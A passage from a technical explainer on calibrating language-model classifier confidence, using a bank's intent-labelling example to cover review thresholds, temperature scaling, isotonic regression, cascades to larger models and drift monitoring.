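The bank could also find a threshold for C by trial and error on a checked sample, where any threshold between 0.90 and 0.99 would reduce C's cost to 640. With a calibrated classifier, the bank can calculate the threshold instead, and recalculate it when the costs change. If an error cost 30, the threshold would rise to 0.967. With B, the bank would then review every message, which would cost 1,000, compared with 1,300 for reviewing only the less confident group. With C, the same threshold would leave the more confident group unreviewed. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine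 Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026) therefore advises checking calibration before setting a threshold.

### When reviewers make mistakes

If a label is still wrong after review with probability *r*, a review costs *c* + *rL* on average. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) shows that reviewing is then cheaper only when

*q* < 1 − *r* − *c* ÷ *L*.

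With the same costs of 1 and 8, the threshold falls as reviewers get worse:

| Reviewer's error rate | Review below | Total cost of reviewing B's 400 uncertain labels |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.875 | 640 |
| 5% | 0.825 | 800 |
| 20% | 0.675 | 1,280 |
| 30% | 0.575 | 1,600 |

At 30%, reviewing costs as much as accepting all 1,000 labels. If reviewers are less reliable than that, B's less confident labels are no longer worth checking.

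A single error rate for reviewers is a simplification, because people also find some messages harder than others. *Risk Is Not Review Value* argues that the order of review should depend on the chance of an error, whether a review can fix it, how much harm it would do and what the review costs. In the notation above, a review saves (1 − *q* − *r*) × *L* − *c* on average.

A message that could belong under either of the two delivery intents might have a confidence of 0.60. Staff get such messages wrong 35% of the time, and an error costs 8. With a review cost of 1, reviewing the message would save (0.40 − 0.35) × 8 − 1 = −0.6, a net loss. A message about a stolen card might have a confidence of 0.85, but an error costs 20 and staff are wrong only 2% of the time, so reviewing it would save (0.15 − 0.02) × 20 − 1 = 1.6. If staff can't check everything, they should start with the messages where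 a review saves most, which may not be the most uncertain ones.

### Temperature scaling

All these calculations need a confidence that can be read as a probability. Recalibration uses labelled examples to convert a model's scores into such probabilities without changing the model.

The simplest method, temperature scaling, uses a single number, *T*. A model computes its probabilities from logits, which are unnormalized scores for each label. Temperature scaling divides every logit *z* by *T* before converting them:

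pᵢ = exp(zᵢ ÷ T) ÷ Σ exp(zⱼ ÷ T)

This is the same as raising each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescaling. With *T* = 2, the top-up message's probabilities of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10 become 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19. A temperature above 1 makes the model less confident and one below 1 makes it more confident, but neither changes which label is most probable.

To choose *T*, the bank needs messages whose right labels it knows. It tries many values of *T* and keeps the one with the lowest average of −ln *p*(right label), a loss that heavily penalizes confident errors. A few hundred messages can be enough because *T* is the only number to fit. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026) fits temperatures for reasoning models on 199 to 300 questions, trying 311 values between 0.1 and 50.

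*Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested temperature scaling on content moderation, using about 1,400 items that models had to flag or leave alone. It fitted one temperature per model on half of the items and tested it on the other half. All six general-purpose models were overconfident, and scaling reduced their ECE by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. The worst, Llama 3.1 8B, needed a temperature of 9, which turns a probability of 0.999 into 0.68.

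Scaling didn't help reviewers find errors, though. With two labels, confidence depends only on the difference between the two logits, so dividing by *T* can't change the order of the items. The benefit of review therefore depended on how well each model had ranked its errors in the first place:

| Model | ECE before scaling | Error rate, all items | Error rate after sending half for review |
|---|---|---|---|
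| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.126 | 13.6% | 4.4% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.127 | 32.2% | 24.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.168 | 17.3% | 8.4% |

The last column covers only the items that stay automated. Qwen and OLMo had almost the same ECE, but reviewing the less confident half would find 84% of Qwen's errors and 62% of OLMo's.

With three or more labels, scaling can change the order. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) gives an example with two inputs, whose probabilities work out as follows:

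| Input | Probabilities at T = 1 | Confidence at T = 1 | Confidence at T = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.576, 0.212, 0.212 | 0.576 | 0.411 |
| 2 | 0.512, 0.463, 0.025 | 0.512 | 0.428 |

At the higher temperature, the top label for input 1 loses probability to both of the less likely labels. Input 2 has only one other label with substantial probability, so its top label loses less. *Rethinking Calibration for Early-Exit Neural Networks* (2025) gives a similar example with four labels, in which raising and lowering the temperature each produce a different order.

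According to the first of these papers, such changes should be very rare, but that estimate covers only inputs that tie exactly at the fitted temperature. Two inputs can also swap places if they tie at some temperature between 1 and the fitted one. The practical effect may still be small. When Heiss and colleagues scaled the averaged probabilities of model ensembles on six text-classification tasks, the accuracy–rejection results didn't visibly change. A bank with 77 intents can check for an effect by recomputing AUROC after scaling.

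### Isotonic regression

Isotonic regression is more flexible. It looks for a function *g* that converts a score *s* into a probability of being right, under the single condition that a higher score never gets a lower probability. With *y* = 1 for a right label and 0 for a wrong one, it minimizes

Σ (yᵢ − g(sᵢ))², where g(s) ≤ g(s′) whenever s ≤ s′.

The procedure sorts the checked labels by score and merges neighbouring groups whenever the lower-scoring one has the higher accuracy. For the ten checked labels used earlier to illustrate AUROC, the result has three steps:

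| Original confidence | Labels | Right | New confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.44 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.52–0.87 | 6 | 4 | 0.67 |
| 0.92–0.98 | 3 | 3 | 1 |

Isotonic regression can give two labels the same score but can't reverse their order. It works on any score, including a margin or a sum of votes, and fitting it only requires knowing whether each label was right. But unlike temperature scaling, it doesn't give new probabilities for the other labels.

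The example also shows that ten labels are far too few, because the confidences of 0 and 1, which imply certainty, are based on one and three labels respectively. AUROC on the same ten labels rises from 0.74 to 0.81, but only because the procedure was fitted to those labels. When Dhar and colleagues compared recalibration methods with only 5 to 15 labelled examples per prompt, isotonic regression reduced the average ECE from 18.1% to 11.1%, the smallest improvement of any method they compared.

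With plenty of data, isotonic regression's extra flexibility could make C identical to B, which a single temperature can't do. If C had only two labels to choose from, the best temperature would be about 2.1, giving confidences of 0.90 and 0.74. With a threshold of 0.875, C would then send the right 400 messages for review. If an error cost only 3, the threshold would be 0.667, and C would again wrongly accept all 400.

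### Using the examples in the prompt

Dhar and colleagues designed their calibrator, CalibFormer, to avoid collecting new labels for every task by using the labelled examples already in the prompt. The language model reads these in order, so its prediction for each example can be compared with the right label before the model reads the next one. This gives a short record of how often the model was right and how confident it was.

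CalibFormer is a small transformer, the type of network that language models use, with 0.61 million parameters. For each example it receives the model's two highest label probabilities, whether the previous prediction was right, and two measures of how much probability the previous right label got. It then estimates the chance that the model's label for the new message is right. Dhar and colleagues trained it on three language models and ten tasks, then tested it on four other models and eight other tasks:

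| Model | Examples in the prompt | ECE, uncorrected | Temperature from the same examples | CalibFormer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | Similar to the message | 18.3% | 8.4% | 6.1% |
| Phi-4-mini | Random | 25.7% | 9.1% | 7.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Similar to the message | 10.2% | 6.6% | 4.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Random | 12.2% | 6.7% | 4.5% |

The temperature column shows the better of two ways to fit a temperature to each prompt. The Gemini results cover only four of the tasks. The test task closest to Banking77 is a set of 60 voice-assistant intents. On that task, CalibFormer cut Phi-4-mini's ECE from 10.7% to 5.2% with similar examples and from 21.2% to 4.9% with random ones.

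Simple temperature scaling accounts for 58% to 90% of CalibFormer's improvement. The transformer design also matters little. In a separate comparison, a logistic regression on a summary of similar information reached an ECE of 5.7%, against CalibFormer's 5.4%. CalibFormer can also make a well-calibrated model's calibration slightly worse. With similar examples, it raised Qwen 3.5 9B's ECE on medical exam questions from 4.4% to 5.6%.

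These results show very little about discrimination. Dhar and colleagues measured accuracy, ECE and the Brier score. Accuracy stayed the same because CalibFormer doesn't change the labels. Phi-4-mini's Brier score improved from 0.476 to 0.422 with similar examples, but better calibration alone could explain that.

A bank that uses the same prompt for every message also has reason to expect little gain. The record on the examples is then identical each time, so CalibFormer's estimates can differ only through the new message's two highest probabilities, which the bank already had. If each message gets its own examples, the record varies and could help to rank messages, but that needs a direct test.

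### Sending uncertain labels to people

The benefit of human review depends heavily on how many items fall below the threshold. *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* (2026) estimates the cost of sending a text to a person whenever Jev's confidence is below 0.9. If people were always right, the median task would reach 94.4% accuracy. It would cost $31 per 1,000 texts at 5 cents per check, or $625 at $1 per check, compared with about 3 cents for Jev alone.

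Judging by those prices, people labelled about 62% of the texts. If the task with the median cost also had the median accuracy, about 15% of the labels Jev kept were wrong, although each had a confidence of at least 0.9. A threshold that suits one task may therefore be too low for another, which is a reason to recalibrate for each task.

In *LLM Performance Predictors*, Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026) built a system that sends doubtful moderation decisions to people. They trained a small model on about 3,500 decisions to predict whether the language model was right. The small model uses the language model's label probabilities, its stated confidence, and whether it answered that the evidence or the policy was inconclusive. For GPT-4o mini, they report a cost of $127 when accepting every label, $138 when using a tuned threshold on the label's probability, and $38 when using the small model's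 score.

These figures exaggerate the savings because the cost formula leaves each caught error out of the total and then subtracts its cost again. Counting each caught error once gives roughly $125 for the learned score and $230 for the label's probability, so using the learned score costs about as much as accepting every label. This is because a review cost about 64% as much as an error, so only labels with less than a 36% chance of being right were worth reviewing.

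The learned score was still much better at finding errors. The published costs imply that each method caught roughly 100 of the 150 errors, but the label's probability needed 339 reviews and the learned score only 148. At the bank's costs of 1 per review and 8 per missed error, the total would be about 720 with the label's probability and 550 with the learned score, compared with 1,200 for accepting every label.

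### Passing uncertain labels to a larger model

In a cascade, a cheap model labels everything and passes the uncertain items to a larger model. The rule for imperfect reviewers also applies, with *c* as the price of the larger model and *r* as its chance of being wrong on that item. If the larger model fails on the same items, passing them on wastes money.

Bouchard (2026) shows in *Is Escalation Worth It?* that the gain from using a score to pass items to a later model, rather than passing them at random, depends on two AUROCs, one for detecting the current model's errors and one for detecting the later model's. The gain is largest when the first AUROC is high and the second is low. On five benchmarks, two-model cascades were on average 2.1 to 8.2 percentage points more accurate than choosing a single model.

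*UCCI* (Kotte, 2026) uses a cascade to extract details such as camera and lens from 75,000 photo searches, which is harder than choosing one label. It averages the margin between the two most likely tokens over the whole answer, converts that average to a chance of error with isotonic regression, and passes the query to the larger model if the chance is above a threshold. The threshold is set to pass on as few queries as possible while reaching an F1 score of 0.91 on separate data. The larger model alone scored 0.932 and the smaller one 0.847.

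Kotte reports a saving of 31%. But the calculation charges a query that goes to the larger model only for that model, although the smaller one has already processed it. Adding the first run changes the costs considerably (1 is the cost of the smaller model):

| Method | Reported cost | Share passed on | Cost including the first run |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCCI | 2.08 | 53% | 2.61 |
| Conformal prediction | 2.18 | 58% | 2.76 |
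| Learned threshold | 2.24 | 61% | 2.85 |
| Entropy threshold | 2.31 | 65% | 2.96 |
| Larger model only | 3.02 | 100% | 3.02 |

UCCI's saving falls to about 13%, and the entropy threshold saves only 2%.

The experiment doesn't support Kotte's claim that calibration explains UCCI's lead. Isotonic regression can't reverse the order of the queries, so a threshold on the uncalibrated margin could send almost exactly the same ones to the larger model. UCCI's advantage over entropy more likely comes from using a different score. The reported drop in ECE from 0.12 to 0.03 is also weak evidence, because Kotte measured it on the data used to fit the correction.

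A cascade can also save money by passing too few items to the larger model. *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (2026) tested cascades for grading students' answers, using the smaller model's stated confidence to decide which answers to pass on. The cascades cut costs by 76% with Claude models, 49% with GPT models and 81% with Gemini models. But the Gemini cascade, which saved the most, was clearly worse than the larger Gemini model alone, because the smaller model's confidence poorly predicted its errors.

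*Cut Costs, Not Accuracy* (2025) sets thresholds that guarantee a chosen level of agreement with the larger model, such as 90%. This does not guarantee the same level of accuracy. If the larger model is right 80% of the time, a cascade that agrees with it on 90% of items could be right on 70% to 90% of them.

### When the threshold stops working

A threshold can become wrong if the model, prompt or data that the bank used to set it changes.

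Sharma and colleagues found that compressing a model to 4 bits lowered the AUROC of its label probability from 0.981 to 0.935, a loss that recalibration can't be expected to reverse.

**The prompt.** Hu swapped the letters for "flag" and "do not flag" in 12 combinations of model and dataset. In four, the model's most common type of error changed, for example from flagging harmless posts to missing harmful ones. Rewording the instructions had this effect in only one. Phi-4-mini's uncorrected ECE was 18.3% with examples similar to the input and 25.7% with random ones, so a temperature fitted with one kind of example may not suit the other.

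In the earlier outage example, B mislabels 80 of 400 top-up messages with a confidence of 0.95. This is above the threshold, so the rule accepts the labels. The errors cost 640, while reviewing all 400 messages would cost 400.

A monitoring routine for the bank could look like this:

1. **Record the setup.** Save the model version, compression, prompt, recalibration and threshold together. Before changing the model or prompt, run the new version on a labelled sample and recalibrate.
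2. **Watch the figures that need no labels.** Each day, compare the share of messages sent for review, the average confidence and the mix of predicted intents with their usual values. A sudden change calls for a closer look, but stable figures don't prove that accuracy is stable.
3. **Check accepted labels.** Each week, audit a fresh random sample of the accepted labels and compare the error rate with the one the confidences imply. For B's confident group, that is 5%, or 10 errors in 200. An alarm at 16 errors would go off by chance in about 4% of weeks and would catch a doubling of the error rate about 86% of the time.
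4. **Check the reviewers.** Have a second person relabel some of the reviewed messages. This gives an estimate of *r*, and the threshold may need to change with it.
5. **Find the cause before recalibrating.** If AUROC is stable but confidence no longer matches accuracy, fit a new temperature or isotonic regression on recent labels. If AUROC has dropped, look for a better score, prompt or model. If the errors are concentrated in one topic, send that topic for review until the bank has fixed the problem.

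Labels from ordinary reviews can help with recalibration, but they come only from messages below the threshold. The bank has to combine them with the random sample of accepted messages and weight the combined set to match the full stream. Without that sample, the recalibration will include no evidence about accepted messages, which nobody normally checks.
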